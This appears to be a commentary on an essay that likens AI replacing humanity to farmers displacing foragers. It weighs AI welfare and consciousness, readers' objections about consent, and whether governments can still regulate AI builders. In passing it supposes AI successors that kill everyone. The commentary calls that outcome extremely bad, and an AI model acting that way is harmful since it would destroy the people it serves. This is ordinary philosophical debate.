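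The essay is right that if AIs can be happy or miserable, their interests count. According to Carlsmith, even Yudkowsky and others who fear AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of conscious machines. But counting AIs' interests doesn't mean we stop counting those of humans. An outsider who cared equally about foragers and farmers would still regard every massacre as a loss, and would prefer farming to spread without any.

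Farmers were the same species as foragers, so there was no doubt that they could enjoy their lives. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson says that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious, and that AI may force us to ask which AIs are. Successors that felt nothing could build a vast civilization that benefited no one in it. If they had feelings, there might eventually be far more of them than there have ever been people, and their happiness could matter a great deal. The essay calls them "sapient", which suggests intelligence, but its moral argument also needs them to have experiences. A reader of an earlier version added that the outcome would be extremely bad even if AIs killed everyone and then enjoyed making paperclips, and that the killing would make them unworthy successors.

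Another reader of that version objected that the first farmers expected to eat the bread with their children, and probably wouldn't have planted anything if they had known it would lead to their replacement. The author agreed that the farmers knew less about the exchange they were making than we do. A third reader pointed out that most foragers never made the exchange, because farmers outnumbered them and then pushed them aside. The author answered that most people today aren't deciding whether to build AI either.

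That makes the two cases more alike, but it is a reason to worry about both. The author could add that no generation has ever chosen its future. Nobody voted for farming, or for the states, slavery and epidemics that followed, and requiring everyone's consent would have blocked nearly every large change in history. That is true, so consent can't be an absolute requirement. But the foragers of Britain and Denmark had no way to know what was coming or to stop the farmers from planting. People in 2026 can argue about AI before it is able to replace them, and their governments can still regulate the companies that build it.
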